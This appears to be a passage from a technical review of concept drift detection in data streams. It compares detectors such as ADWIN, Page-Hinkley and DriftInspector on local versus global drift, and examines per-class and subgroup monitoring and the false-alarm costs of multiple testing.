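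That loss of accuracy is hard to reconcile with the finding about leaf updates, because trees without detectors also update their leaves. The trees in the adaptive forest may simply have had settings that let them learn faster.

### Other monitors and noisier data

ADWIN doesn't need to accumulate a fixed number of errors, so it can be the first monitor to detect a large drift. With a few thousand old results in the window, its formula requires only about 30 new ones to confirm a 50-point rise in the error rate. Minato and colleagues compared the monitors on simulated financial price series with 1,080 drifts in total. The Page-Hinkley test detected none of them when it monitored the adaptive forest, and 932 when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree without drift handling. ADWIN detected 1,063 with the adaptive forest.

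The external ADWIN lost this advantage when it checked for drift less often than the detectors inside the forest did. By default, River's ADWIN checks only once every 32 examples. With this setting, and with the forest's detectors checking after every example, the external ADWIN missed more than half of the drifts above 35 points. When both checked after every example, it missed fewer than 5% of the drifts above 30 points.

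The evidence for missed drifts comes almost entirely from artificial data with prompt labels, and mainly from ensembles of Hoeffding trees. The Page-Hinkley test also failed completely on the financial series with a related ensemble, Streaming Random Patches, but Minato and colleagues did not test neural networks, which update differently. The effect applies to detectors that accumulate evidence. The researchers confirmed it for Page-Hinkley and for EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the distance between errors, but they rely on the theoretical argument for DDM itself.

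On real data, the forest caused a different problem by setting off extra alarms. In recordings of flying insects, the classifiers were wrong on 16% to 26% of examples even before a drift. In one of these streams, which had a single gradual change, the Page-Hinkley test raised 7 alarms when it monitored a single tree and 86 when it monitored the forest. Random runs of errors led the forest to replace good trees with poorly trained ones, whose mistakes set off further alarms. Three streams of bank account fraud data showed almost no rise in errors, so they could not be used to test the race.

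## How drift detectors performed on local and global drift

A drift should be easier to detect from the overall error rate alone when it affects more of the stream. Aguiar and Cano (2024) tested this on their 2,760 artificial streams, which have two, three, five or ten classes and two, five or ten features. Except for 24 stationary streams, each contains one drift at a known moment, which either happens at once or spreads over 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. The detectors monitored a plain Hoeffding tree, which kept learning from every label. The researchers mention nine detectors, but their tables list eleven.

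### Counting hits, false alarms and delay

An alarm counted as a hit if it came within 5,000 examples (5% of a stream) of the drift. All other alarms counted as false, and a drift with no alarm in that period counted as missed. Recall is the share of drifts that a detector found, precision is the share of its alarms that were hits, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The delay is an average over hits only, so missed drifts do not lengthen it.

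The limit of 5,000 examples makes small drifts harder to detect in time. Under its basic formula, ADWIN can confirm a rise in the error rate within that limit only if the rise is at least four or five percentage points. If half of one class in ten drifts, the error rate can rise by at most five points, even if the classifier gets every affected example wrong. Slow changes are also harder to detect in time, because if the limit runs from the start of a change that takes 10,000 examples, it expires halfway through.

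### Recall by extent

The table gives the recall of seven of the detectors and the average number of alarms they raised on a stationary stream of 100,000 examples. HDDM is a variant of DDM with a threshold based on the Hoeffding bound, and KSWIN compares the distribution of recent results with that of older ones.

| Detector | Single-class local | Multi-class local | Single-class global | Multi-class global | Alarms without drift |
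|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 22% | 30% | 39% | 43% | 4 |
| Page-Hinkley | 64% | 71% | 76% | 76% | 12 |
| HDDM | 67% | 81% | 69% | 79% | 42 |
| KSWIN | 32% | 44% | 34% | 49% | 10 |
| RDDM | 32% | 26% | 28% | 22% | 28 |
| DDM | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 3 |
| EDDM | 97% | 96% | 91% | 95% | 62,914 |

Aguiar and Cano conclude that single-class local drift is the hardest to detect, followed by multi-class local, single-class global and multi-class global drift. ADWIN's recall rose in that order. The Page-Hinkley test's recall did too, except that it was the same for both kinds of global drift. Both detectors were also slower to detect local drift. ADWIN's average delay was 2,728 examples for single-class local drift and 1,909 for single-class global drift.

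The order does not hold for most of the other detectors. HDDM and KSWIN detected multi-class local drifts more often than single-class global ones. This would make sense if the affected share s matters more than the category, because partial changes in many classes can affect more examples than a complete change in one class. RDDM almost reverses the order, with its highest recall on single-class local drift and its lowest on multi-class global drift.

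### Hits by chance

EDDM raised about two alarms for every three examples on stationary streams, so it was almost certain to raise one soon after a drift, which explains its recall. Its average delay was 15 examples, and its precision rounds to zero.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree with the other detectors. Suppose a detector raises n false alarms at random moments in a stream. Each one misses a given window of 5,000 examples with a probability of 95%, so the chance that at least one falls inside is

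1 − 0.95ⁿ

Based on the false alarms that each detector raised on stationary streams, the recall expected by chance is about 18% for ADWIN, 47% for Page-Hinkley and 88% for HDDM. ADWIN's recall of 22% on single-class local drift is therefore only slightly better than chance. Its delay of 2,728 examples is also close to that of randomly timed alarms, which would come about 2,500 examples into the window on average. Its recall of 43% on multi-class global drift is well above chance, so the extent of drift probably affects ADWIN more than the raw recall suggests.

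HDDM's recall is below 88% in every category, so its hits are poor evidence that it detected anything. This also means its alarms were not spread evenly. They may have clustered early, while the tree was still learning quickly, in which case the true chance levels are lower than these figures.

DDM's recall of about 5% is also below the 13% expected by chance, given its three false alarms per stream. The coding of the signal may partly explain this. The published formula codes a correct prediction as 1 and a mistake as 0, but DDM is designed to count mistakes. If the experiments followed the formula literally, DDM would have raised alarms when the tree improved. But the values could also have been swapped only in the printed formula, not in the experiments.

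### Precision and F1

ADWIN's precision over all drifting streams was 7%, so about 13 of every 14 alarms were false. This makes ADWIN look worse than it is, because each stream has only one drift. Even a detector that finds every drift has a precision of only 20% if it also raises four false alarms per stream. At a support desk that receives 1,000 messages a day, a stream would last 100 days. ADWIN would raise a false alarm about once every 26 days, and the Page-Hinkley test would raise one every eight days.

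Page-Hinkley's F1 varied little with the extent of the drift. It was 9.6% for single-class local drift, 9.7% for multi-class local, 10.9% for single-class global and 9.2% for multi-class global. Recall was 12 points higher on multi-class global drift than on single-class local drift, but F1 was slightly lower because false alarms also increased. Recall and precision together imply that Page-Hinkley raised about 12 false alarms per stream on single-class local drift and 15 on multi-class global drift, compared with 3.9 and 5.0 for ADWIN.

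Aguiar and Cano's tables for their two best detectors do not support their claim that more localized drifts tended to cause more false alarms. A likely reason larger drifts caused more false alarms is that they keep the tree's error rate changing for more than 5,000 examples, and every alarm after that limit counts as false.

### Which changes the detectors found

The type of change mattered at least as much as its extent. In each cell below, the first number is ADWIN's recall and the second is Page-Hinkley's, in percent. A dash means the benchmark has no such drift. The row for an emerging class gives ranges because the two generators produced separate sets of streams with that drift.

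| Change | Single-class local | Multi-class local | Single-class global | Multi-class global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A class emerges | – | – | 52–58 / 85–94 | – |
| Clusters swap classes | – | 43 / 85 | – | 69 / 92 |
| Clusters vanish and return | 38 / 67 | 48 / 73 | 58 / 92 | 58 / 85 |
| Clusters move | 21 / 58 | 20 / 64 | 21 / 54 | 28 / 67 |
| Clusters merge | 21 / 63 | 19 / 65 | 21 / 60 | 20 / 60 |
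| Clusters split | 21 / 60 | 20 / 68 | 19 / 60 | 20 / 58 |

The tree misclassifies every example of an emerging class at first, so d is at its maximum, and in the sudden versions the errors arrive all at once. ADWIN's average delay was 1,104 examples with one generator and 1,198 with the other, the shortest for any single-class drift.

A swap of clusters also causes a large d. The swapped examples look the same as before but have new labels, so the tree, which learned the old ones, is at first wrong about nearly all of them. The affected share is also large because a swap involves at least two classes. Swapping only part of the clusters lowered ADWIN's recall from 69% to 43%.

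Both detectors fairly often found the drifts in which clusters vanish, even though absent clusters cause no errors. Aguiar and Cano attribute this to the large change in errors when data disappear and come back. Errors can fall as well as rise. If one of two classes stops occurring, for example, the tree can soon predict the other class every time and make no mistakes. ADWIN compares two averages, so an improvement can trigger it as easily as a decline.

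In the last three rows, ADWIN found about a fifth of the drifts, close to what chance would produce, whether part of one class or all of several classes had moved. Aguiar and Cano explain that clusters move, merge and split step by step, so errors don't rise suddenly and the tree can learn the new positions along the way. A cluster may also end up in a region where the tree already predicts its class, in which case d is close to zero even though the whole class has changed. The tree was most accurate on streams of this kind, so many of the missed drifts probably did little harm.

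The effect of extent is therefore clear only for changes that raise the error rate quickly, and these changes mostly determine the overall ranking of the four categories.

Aguiar and Cano suggest that ADWIN does worse than Page-Hinkley when the tree adapts quickly, because ADWIN compares newer results with older ones and the two soon look alike again, while Page-Hinkley's running total retains the evidence of the drift. Minato and colleagues found the reverse with adaptive forests, where Page-Hinkley missed large drifts that ADWIN detected. Both results could hold if the single tree recovered slowly enough for Page-Hinkley's total to reach its threshold. Page-Hinkley's false alarms, three times as many as ADWIN's, also raise its recall.

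### The number of classes

The F1 scores of both ADWIN and Page-Hinkley fell as the number of classes in the stream increased. The drop was clearest for single-class global drift, as expected from dilution. The number of classes had little effect on the scores for multi-class global drift.

Single-class local drift was hardest to detect in streams with two classes, even though the affected share is largest there. Aguiar and Cano compare this case to an imbalanced stream, in which a change may hardly affect the classifier's errors, but this does not explain why drift would be easier to detect with three or five classes.

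Part of the answer may be that d grows with the number of classes. Suppose the tree is right about 90% of a class, and after the drift its predictions for that class are no better than a random choice among k classes. Then d is 0.9 − 1/k, which is 40 points for two classes and 80 points for ten. If the whole class drifts and all classes are equally common, the overall error rate rises by

(0.9 − 1/k) / k

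This is 20 points for two classes, 19 for three, 14 for five and 8 for ten. The two-class case loses most of its advantage over the three-class case, but it still isn't the hardest.

### Drifting subgroups from 1% to 100% of the data

Giobergia and colleagues tested DDM, EDDM, HDDM and FHDDM, a faster version of HDDM, on drift in subgroups of loan applicants that ranged from 1% of the data to all of it. For each subgroup size, they ran 100 experiments, half with drift and half without.

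Unlike in Aguiar and Cano's task, a detector only had to establish whether a stream of 200,000 applicants contained a drift, and the timing of its alarms did not matter. The researchers counted the alarms on each stream and reported a drift if the count passed a threshold, which they set using 30% of the experiments. A detector that raises 10 alarms on every stable stream can still do well by this method if it raises 20 on drifting ones.

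The detectors scored almost perfectly when the drifting subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but poorly when it was smaller, because they missed drifts. As the subgroup grew, DDM's misses dropped first, while EDDM still missed drifts in larger subgroups. The false alarm rate hardly changed with subgroup size, as expected, because the streams used to measure it contained no drift.

A 10% subgroup affects as many examples as a complete change in one of ten classes, but Aguiar and Cano's detectors did much worse on that kind of change. The design of the loan experiments favoured the detectors in several ways. The decision tree was frozen, so its extra errors continued to the end of the stream and the detectors had about 100,000 applicants in which to notice them. Aguiar and Cano's Hoeffding tree kept learning, and alarms after 5,000 examples came too late. Giobergia and colleagues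 also tuned each detector on the same kind of data that they used for the test. The 10% mark is therefore best read as a favourable figure for a model that nobody updates.

How large a subgroup must be before its drift shows in a classifier's errors may also depend on the loan rules. The subgroup has to be larger when the old and new rules largely agree. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, found that drifts in streams from the same loan generator hardly changed a classifier's accuracy, even when they affected all applicants.

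### Evidence from real data

Aguiar and Cano also ran their detectors on eight streams of insect recordings with known change points. ADWIN had the highest F1 on five of them. Its best score was 48%, on a stream with five sudden changes, where it detected all five and raised 11 false alarms. All the changes in these recordings were multi-class global, so the results can't be used to compare local and global drift.

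Cerqueira and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They inserted artificial drifts into seven real datasets and tested 14 detectors with a Hoeffding tree. For one kind of drift, they relabelled all examples of one class as another. For a second, they shuffled the order of the input features, which affects every class. The table shows the recall for sudden drifts, averaged over the datasets. SEED and STEPD compare recent results with older ones.

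| Detector | One class relabelled | Features shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 58% | 93% |
| STEPD | 58% | 92% |
| ADWIN | 47% | 55% |
| RDDM | 29% | 11% |
| DDM | 21% | 4% |
| Page-Hinkley | 7% | 0% |

The detectors that compare a recent window with older results found the wider drift more often than the narrower drift, as one would expect, but DDM, RDDM and Page-Hinkley found it less often. Large but short-lived rises in the error rate could produce this pattern, as they did for the accumulating detectors in tests by Minato and colleagues, but Cerqueira and colleagues did not report how quickly the tree recovered.

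The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of extent. Relabelling changes P(y|x) but not the inputs, whereas shuffling the features changes the inputs. The relabelled class varied in size too, because the researchers chose the class at random in each of the 50 trials per dataset. A test of extent alone would apply the same change to a growing share of a real dataset.

### Rankings that change with the test

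Cerqueira and colleagues ranked detectors very differently from Aguiar and Cano. STEPD was among the worst in the artificial benchmark, where it averaged more than 4,600 alarms per stationary stream, but among the best on the real datasets. The Page-Hinkley test was one of the two best in the artificial benchmark but one of the two worst on the real datasets.

Settings explain some of this. Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings by testing 30 random configurations on six datasets and using the best one on the seventh. They attribute most of STEPD's success to this tuning, but it did not help Page-Hinkley. Deadlines probably matter too. Cerqueira and colleagues gave detectors between 500 and 2,500 examples to detect a drift, depending on the dataset. Page-Hinkley's hits in the artificial benchmark took 1,867 examples on average, so many of them would have been too late under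 these deadlines.

A detector's performance can also depend on the classifier it monitors. On a dataset of electricity prices with one class relabelled, Page-Hinkley's F1 was 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, an ensemble that concentrates on examples its earlier members got wrong. Page-Hinkley moved from near the bottom of the detector ranking to a tie for second place. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely the same for all five classifiers they tried, which is true of the top detectors but not of Page-Hinkley.

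In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) object to existing tests mainly because the classifier influences the results. They ran three detectors on one stream with gradual drift. DDM raised a false alarm about every 238,000 examples with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent, and about every 1,400 with a Hoeffding tree. DDM ranked first with naive Bayes and last with the tree on a common combined score, which is the time between false alarms divided by the detection delay and multiplied by the share of drifts found.

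A detector may raise several alarms during one bad period. Some researchers count the extra alarms as false, while others ignore them. Iovine and colleagues also object to this treatment, and put the extra alarms in a separate category that counts neither for nor against the detector.

Iovine and colleagues remove the classifier's influence by replacing it with a simple program called Sliding Heatmap. It divides the input space into a grid, counts the classes in each cell over the last W examples and predicts the most common one. After a sudden drift, the next W examples replace all the old ones in the counts, so the researchers also use W as the deadline for an alarm. In tests with ten detectors on 16 streams, ADWIN found drifts most often, while Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow. In Aguiar and Cano's artificial benchmark, Page-Hinkley raised more false alarms than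 ADWIN.

Iovine and colleagues did not vary the extent of the drift, but their design would suit such a test. Old examples leave the window after W steps whether one class or every class has changed, so small and large drifts would disturb the predictions for the same length of time. With a Hoeffding tree, the extent can also affect how fast the classifier recovers, and the two effects are hard to separate.

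These disagreements may only be about which detector is best. Comparing one detector's results on local and global drift is a safer way to judge the effect of extent, because the classifier, settings and deadline stay the same. The result still depends on the deadline, since a longer one gives the detector more time to accumulate evidence of a small drift.

### Accuracy as a substitute for detection scores

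In real streams nobody knows when drifts occur, so many researchers judge a detector by the accuracy of a classifier that restarts after each alarm. Komorniczak tested this method by calculating how accuracy correlated with eight measures of detection quality. She used streams of 500 blocks of 200 examples and an artificial detector that raised alarms at random, with a probability tied to the number of drifts. After each alarm, she trained a new classifier on the current block and used it to make predictions until the next alarm.

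Accuracy was most closely related to the share of missed drifts, rising as that share fell. Several other measures, including the false alarm rate and the average distance between an alarm and the nearest drift, got worse as accuracy rose, but these relations were weaker. Extra restarts reduce accuracy only slightly and sometimes improve it. Komorniczak cites an experiment by Albert Bifet in which restarting a classifier at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than any of the detectors tested.

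The relation also varied with the data. It was strong in streams where drift caused a clear fall in accuracy and almost absent in three of the seven generators, including the one for loan applications. If a local drift affects 2% of the examples, a detector that finds it and one that misses it can differ by at most two points in overall accuracy. A study of drift extent that relied on overall accuracy would therefore overlook detectors' failures to find local drift.

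Komorniczak points out that all her data were artificial and that her random detector could not represent extreme cases, such as a detector that never raises an alarm. Her classifiers also learned nothing between alarms, so a missed drift does more harm than it would with an online learner.

### The argument that drift detection is ill-posed

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) question drift detection itself. A detector compares samples from two periods, and each sample only approximates the concept at one moment. Their example is a quantity whose average climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. If a detector splits the record in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 5, half of the real change. If it splits near the end, the newer part describes the present well, but the older part blends many earlier concepts. Nobody can choose the right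 split without knowing the true process, so an alarm shows that two samples differ but not what changed or when.

The argument applies especially to local drift, because detecting a change that affects few examples requires a long sample, which is more likely to span several concepts. If one class in ten changes for 10,000 examples and then changes back, only about 1,000 of those examples contain evidence of the drift. No window could supply the roughly 27,000 results that ADWIN's basic formula requires to detect a two-point rise, because the change lasts for only 10,000.

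Their second argument is that nobody can check the alarms on real data. Better accuracy after an alarm does not prove that drift occurred, because training on recent data often helps even without drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared 22 methods on 11 real streams. A random forest periodically retrained on all past data, without a detector, had a median rank of 3. An adaptive random forest with built-in detectors had a median rank of 2, but it could learn from each label immediately. When they restricted it to the same update schedule, one of their two periodically retrained forests had the highest accuracy on all 11 streams.

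This result is weaker evidence about detectors than it seems, because the experiment mostly compares forests with each other. Comparing the same classifier with and without a detector is fairer, and shows that the detectors helped somewhat. The median rank was 13 for the plain Hoeffding tree, 12 with ADWIN and 9 with DDM. Restarting the tree at fixed intervals left its median rank at 13. The retrained forest also needs the whole archive, which a small sensor could not store.

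Inserting drifts into real data partly resolves the objection about checking, because Cerqueira and colleagues know exactly when each drift begins and still keep the real features. But they first shuffle each dataset to remove unknown drifts, which also removes seasonal and other patterns over time. Their scores therefore measure how well a detector finds a known change in otherwise stable data, not whether a particular alarm in a live stream is genuine.

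Gower-Winter and colleagues accept the theory of concept drift but argue that a yes-or-no alarm gives the user too little to act on. They want researchers to work on where and how a stream has changed. For a local drift, that information shows which part of the classifier needs attention. Aguiar and Cano make a similar recommendation based on their own results, proposing detectors that look for drift within individual classes.

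## Monitoring each class, subgroup or region separately

A separate monitor for each queue keeps the mistakes of the other nine queues out of the count. Take again the drift in which one of ten equally common classes goes from an error rate of 10% to 30%. A monitor that counts only this class's messages registers the full rise of 20 points. By the three-standard-deviation test, it needs

n = 9 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.2² ≈ 20

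messages from the class. About 200 messages of the whole stream contain these 20, whereas a monitor of the overall error rate needs 2,025.

With p for the old error rate, s for the drifting class's share of the stream and d for the rise in its error rate, the numbers of stream messages are

overall monitor: 9p(1 − p) / (s²d²)

separate monitor: 9p(1 − p) / (s d²)

A small share s delays the separate monitor only because examples of the class arrive more slowly, so the wait grows as 1/s. In the overall count, the other classes also dilute the rise, so the wait grows as 1/s². The table compares the two waits for the same drift.

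| Drifting class's share of the stream | Overall monitor | Separate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81 messages | 41 messages |
| 10% | 2,025 | 203 |
| 1% | 202,500 | 2,025 |
| 0.1% | 20,250,000 | 20,250 |

At 1,000 messages a day, a separate monitor would let the company notice the failure of a 1% class after two days instead of more than six months. For a 0.1% class, it would still take three weeks.

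### Choosing which messages to count together

A monitored group rarely matches the drift exactly. If the group makes up a share g of the stream and contains all the affected messages, the wait is

9p(1 − p) g / (s²d²)

messages, which is shortest when the group contains nothing else. Suppose half of one class drifts. The overall monitor needs 8,100 messages, a monitor of the whole class needs 810, and a monitor of the drifting half needs 405.

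Separate monitors detect a change more slowly than an overall monitor when the stream is divided by a variable unrelated to the change. Customers in Portugal send 5% of the messages in every queue. If the error rate on their messages rises from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate rises by one point, and the overall monitor again needs 8,100 messages to detect the change. The error rate in each queue also rises by only one point, so each class monitor needs 8,100 messages from its own queue, which arrive over 81,000 messages of the stream. A monitor for customers in Portugal would need about 20 of their messages, which arrive within about 405 messages of the stream.

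Separate monitors are also slower when every class drifts, because each one needs 20 messages from its own class, while an overall monitor needs only 20 in total. A company that wants to detect both local and global drift should keep the overall monitor and add the class monitors.

### The price of many tests

Each additional monitor can raise false alarms. A stable count exceeds the three-standard-deviation margin by chance in about one in 740 checks. With ten independent monitors, at least one does so in about one in 75 rounds of checks. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed chance of a false alarm by the number of monitors, which widens each margin. The table shows the effect on the 20-point rise if the total risk of a false alarm stays the same.

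| Monitors | Margin in standard deviations | Examples needed from the drifting group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 50 |
| 192,099 | 5.7 | 72 |

The number of messages needed grows slowly because the chance of a large deviation falls steeply as the margin widens. Ten class monitors with the wider margin need about 300 messages from the stream, still far fewer than 2,025.

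These figures rely on the bell curve, which fits small counts badly. If the error rate on a class is stable at 10%, the classifier makes seven or more mistakes in 20 messages, enough to exceed a three-standard-deviation margin, about 0.24% of the time. This is nearly twice the 0.13% that the bell curve predicts. Calculating the exact chance or waiting for more examples is safer for rare groups.

*One or two things we know about concept drift* shows the same problem with features instead of classes. The researchers ran a detector that tests each feature separately on stable samples of 250 examples. As they added features, its scores looked more and more like drift, because it became more likely that at least one feature would differ by chance.

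The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, so a few may be false if most are real. With ten monitors and a limit of 5%, the program calculates for each monitor the probability that chance alone would produce a change that large. It sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.5%, the second with 1%, and so on up to 5%. It then finds the last probability that is within its limit and raises an alarm for the corresponding monitor and all those before it.

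*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) compares the options in a simulation with 20 features, five of which drift. Without any correction, the tests found 99.8% of the drifting features, but 26% of the alarms were false. The Bonferroni correction nearly eliminated false alarms but found only 61% of the drifting features, while Benjamini-Hochberg found 91% with 5% false alarms. This ranking is expected, but the figures are doubtful. Testing 15 stable features at the 5% level should produce fewer than one false alarm on average alongside five correct ones, so about 11% of alarms should be false, not 26%.

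### Recall and precision for each class

A per-class monitor can track recall and precision as well as errors. Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, give the example of a factory that classifies products as defective or fine. Of every 100 products, 20 are defective. At first, the classifier finds 15 of these and wrongly flags 15 fine products. Later, it finds only five and wrongly flags five. It makes 20 mistakes both times, so a monitor of the overall error rate detects no change, although recall on defective products has dropped from 75% to 25%. Precision on defective products would not reveal the drift either, because half of the flagged products are defective in both periods.

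Their method, Linear Four Rates, therefore tracks recall and precision for both classes. It takes in only the predicted and the true class of each example, and works with any two-class classifier:

1. When a true label arrives, the program updates two of the four rates, namely the recall of the true class and the precision of the predicted class. The new value is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the prediction was correct.
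2. The program looks up how far each rate could stray by chance if nothing had changed. Wang and Abraham obtain these limits in advance by simulating many random sequences of right and wrong answers.
3. If any rate crosses a warning limit, the program starts to store examples. If a rate then crosses a stricter limit, the program raises an alarm and passes on the stored examples as a sample of the new concept. If all rates return to normal first, it cancels the warning.

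Wang and Abraham report that their method missed fewer drifts than earlier detectors and found them sooner. With the weight of 0.9, however, it can detect only large changes, because such an average is about as precise as a plain average of 19 examples. For a class with a recall of 90%, the standard deviation is then about 7 points. If the margin is three standard deviations, a lasting fall of 20 points is at the limit of detection, and a fall of 5 points would usually look like chance variation. A weight closer to 1 would make smaller changes detectable but delay the alarm.

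With ten queues, the same idea would give 20 rates. Recall shows which class's messages are sent to the wrong queue, and precision shows which queue receives them. A fall in precision alone is harder to interpret. For example, the refunds queue loses precision if customers send fewer refund requests but just as many misrouted messages arrive.

A change in the four rates proves that the data have changed, but the data can also change while the rates stay the same. Wang and Abraham therefore go too far when they claim that their method can detect every kind of concept drift. For example, if the sorter gets worse at refund requests from the chat window and improves by the same amount on those sent by email, all the rates for refunds may stay the same.

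### A detector that learns what each class looks like

Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams*, monitor the examples instead of the classifier's mistakes. Their detector, RBM-IM, takes small batches of labeled examples and lists the classes that have changed in the latest batch.

RBM-IM is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with one layer for an example's features, one for its class and a hidden layer between them. It learns which combinations of features and class are probable. To check an example, the program calculates the hidden layer from the features and class, then reconstructs the example from that layer. The reconstruction is usually good for familiar combinations and poor for new ones. The program tracks the average reconstruction error separately for each class and raises an alarm for a class if its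 error changes significantly. The network continues training on new batches, and its training formula prevents common classes from dominating.

This lets RBM-IM respond to changes before they cause mistakes, but some of these changes may never cause any. If the web form adds a new line to every message, the reconstruction error could rise in all ten queues while the sorter works as well as before. Like a recall monitor, RBM-IM also needs the true classes.

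Korycki and Krawczyk expect detectors that monitor each class separately to be useful in cybersecurity, where attackers change one type of attack to get past new defences while legitimate transactions stay the same. But attacks of that type may be rare, and no training formula can make up for missing examples. If a class makes up 1% of the stream, a batch of 100 examples contains one example of it on average, and more than a third of such batches contain none.

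### Testing thousands of subgroups at once

Class monitors need only the labels, but a subgroup such as customers in Portugal has to be defined by features, and the company may not know in advance which subgroups matter. Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues address this with DriftInspector, which monitors every sufficiently common combination of feature values.

The program first searches the training data for all combinations of attributes that cover at least 1% of the examples. One combination might be "woman, under 36, employed in the private sector". In Adult, a standard income dataset describing 48,842 people, it finds 192,099 such subgroups, most of which overlap with many others.

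Next, the program calculates the accuracy of every subgroup in a reference window, taken from a period when the model worked well, and in a current window. Doing this one subgroup at a time would be slow, so the program uses matrix multiplication. It stores each person as a row of ones and zeros, with an entry for each possible feature value. In a subgroup with three conditions, each condition has a weight of one third. Multiplying the row by these weights gives 1 if the person meets all three conditions and at most two thirds otherwise, so rounding down leaves a 1 only for members. A second multiplication counts the right and wrong predictions in all subgroups. The researchers found this at least 100 times faster than running any of the other detectors on each subgroup.

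For each subgroup, the program then computes

t = |m₁ − m₂| / √(v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the estimated accuracies in the two windows and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of those estimates. It ranks the subgroups by t and raises an alarm if any t exceeds 5. The whole dataset also counts as a subgroup, so DriftInspector includes an overall monitor.

The threshold of 5 compensates for the number of tests. With a threshold of 3, about 500 of the 192,099 subgroups would exceed it by chance in each comparison. With 5, the expected number is about 0.1. False alarms on Adult were rarer still, occurring in 1.6% of the streams without drift, probably because overlapping subgroups tend to cross the threshold together.

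But the strict threshold requires many examples. If a subgroup's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, t reaches 5 only when each window contains about 190 of its members. The simple test needed only 20 examples, less than a ninth as many, because its threshold was lower and it did not have uncertainty from two windows. In the Adult experiments, a window held about 4,070 people, so the smallest subgroups had about 41 members in it. Their accuracy would have to fall by about 50 points to set off an alarm.

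### Results on inserted drifts

The researchers tested the method by changing the labels of some members of a randomly chosen subgroup. They trained the model on half of the Adult data, froze it, and split the other half into 30 batches. The first ten batches had no drift, the next ten had more and more changed labels, and the last ten had a constant level of drift.

Averaged over subgroups of many sizes, DriftInspector missed 15% of the drifts, DDM 25% and ADWIN 45%. All the methods were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up at least 10% of the data, so the gap comes from smaller subgroups. In a second experiment, the researchers blurred photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. DriftInspector missed 2% of the drifts and raised no false alarms, while DDM missed 12% and ADWIN 24%.

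These figures are probably somewhat better than DriftInspector would achieve in use. For the main results, the researchers took its reference window from the batches before the transition and its current window from those after it, so neither window mixed old and new data. In use, a sliding window would contain a mixture for some time, which would delay the alarm. The researchers also used the same Adult data both to find that a threshold of about 5 worked best for small subgroups and to report the results.

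Monitoring subgroups did little harm when the drift was global. DriftInspector classified every stream correctly in two of four artificial datasets, including SEA, where ADWIN reached 84%. In the third, it classified 89% of streams correctly, slightly fewer than ADWIN and Page-Hinkley. In the fourth, it was right for only half the streams, and the other detectors did about the same.

### Why overlapping subgroups blur the answer

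An alarm from DriftInspector comes with a ranked list of subgroups, but the one that drifted may not be at the top. In one experiment, the researchers blurred photographs that were all labelled young, wavy hair, big lips and lipstick, which made up 7.5% of the test images. DriftInspector detected the drift easily, with a t of 39.8, but ranked this subgroup only 17th.

Many of the subgroups ranked above the drifting one were subsets of it. The top one had three additional labels, heavy make-up, an oval face and arched eyebrows. Its accuracy had fallen by 91 points, compared with 62 for the full subgroup, and this outweighed its smaller number of images in the ranking. A manager who read only the top of the list might therefore look for a cause connected with eyebrows. Larger groups that only partly overlap with the drifting one also lose accuracy, because they contain some of the same images.

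The researchers shorten the list by dropping a subgroup when a more general one has nearly the same t. The drifting subgroup then rises to second place, behind a version with heavy make-up instead of lipstick, which ranks first because the two labels usually occur together in these photographs. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the top ten subgroups still scored 0.98 for the photographs and 0.71 for Adult, compared with about 0.31 and 0.15 for random rankings.

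The method can only find subgroups that the recorded features can describe and that were common enough in the training data. If the company does not record the customer's country, there may be no combination of features that matches the customers in Portugal. A kind of customer who first appears after training has no monitor.

### Locating the drifting examples

Another approach, which needs no predefined groups, looks for individual examples that are much more typical of one period than the other, as in the definition of the drifting region. *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes several ways to do this, most of which compare the mix of old and new data within small neighbourhoods.

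The kdq-tree method divides the input space into boxes by halving the range of one feature after another, as long as a box contains enough data, and compares how many old and new examples fall into each box. LDD-DIS finds the nearest neighbours of each example, divides the number of neighbours from one period by the number from the other and subtracts 1. The result is close to 0 if the mix is even. LDD-DIS then shuffles the dates and repeats the calculation to find out how much the result can differ from 0 by chance.

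If half the messages in the sample are from before the change, about 50 of a stable message's 100 nearest neighbours should be old, with a standard deviation of 5. A message with 90 new neighbours is almost certainly drifting, but one with 57 could easily be stable. With only ten neighbours, even eight new ones would be weak evidence of drift.

A third approach trains a model to predict from a message whether it came before or after the change. If the model can do no better than the overall proportions, the message is not drifting. An algorithm that Hinder and colleagues published in 2023 leaves out one message at a time, trains the model on all the others and uses it to predict which period the missing one came from. It then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the prediction and the overall proportions. In the earlier printer example, a good model would give a printer message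 a 91% chance of coming from the later week, which is a divergence of 0.39. Any other message would get 45%, a divergence of 0.005. A threshold between the two divergences would mark only the printer messages.

This requires a reliable date for the change, so somebody has to detect the drift first. Leaving out one message at a time also means training one model per message.

### Good groups or strong tests

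Hinder and colleagues (2026) explain why methods that test local groups tend to fail on images and other data with many features. Methods like the kdq-tree ignore the dates when they form groups, so a group may mix drifting and stable examples. A decision tree that predicts the date forms better groups, but it also picks up accidental patterns in its training data. The groups therefore have to be tested on separate examples, which leaves fewer for training.

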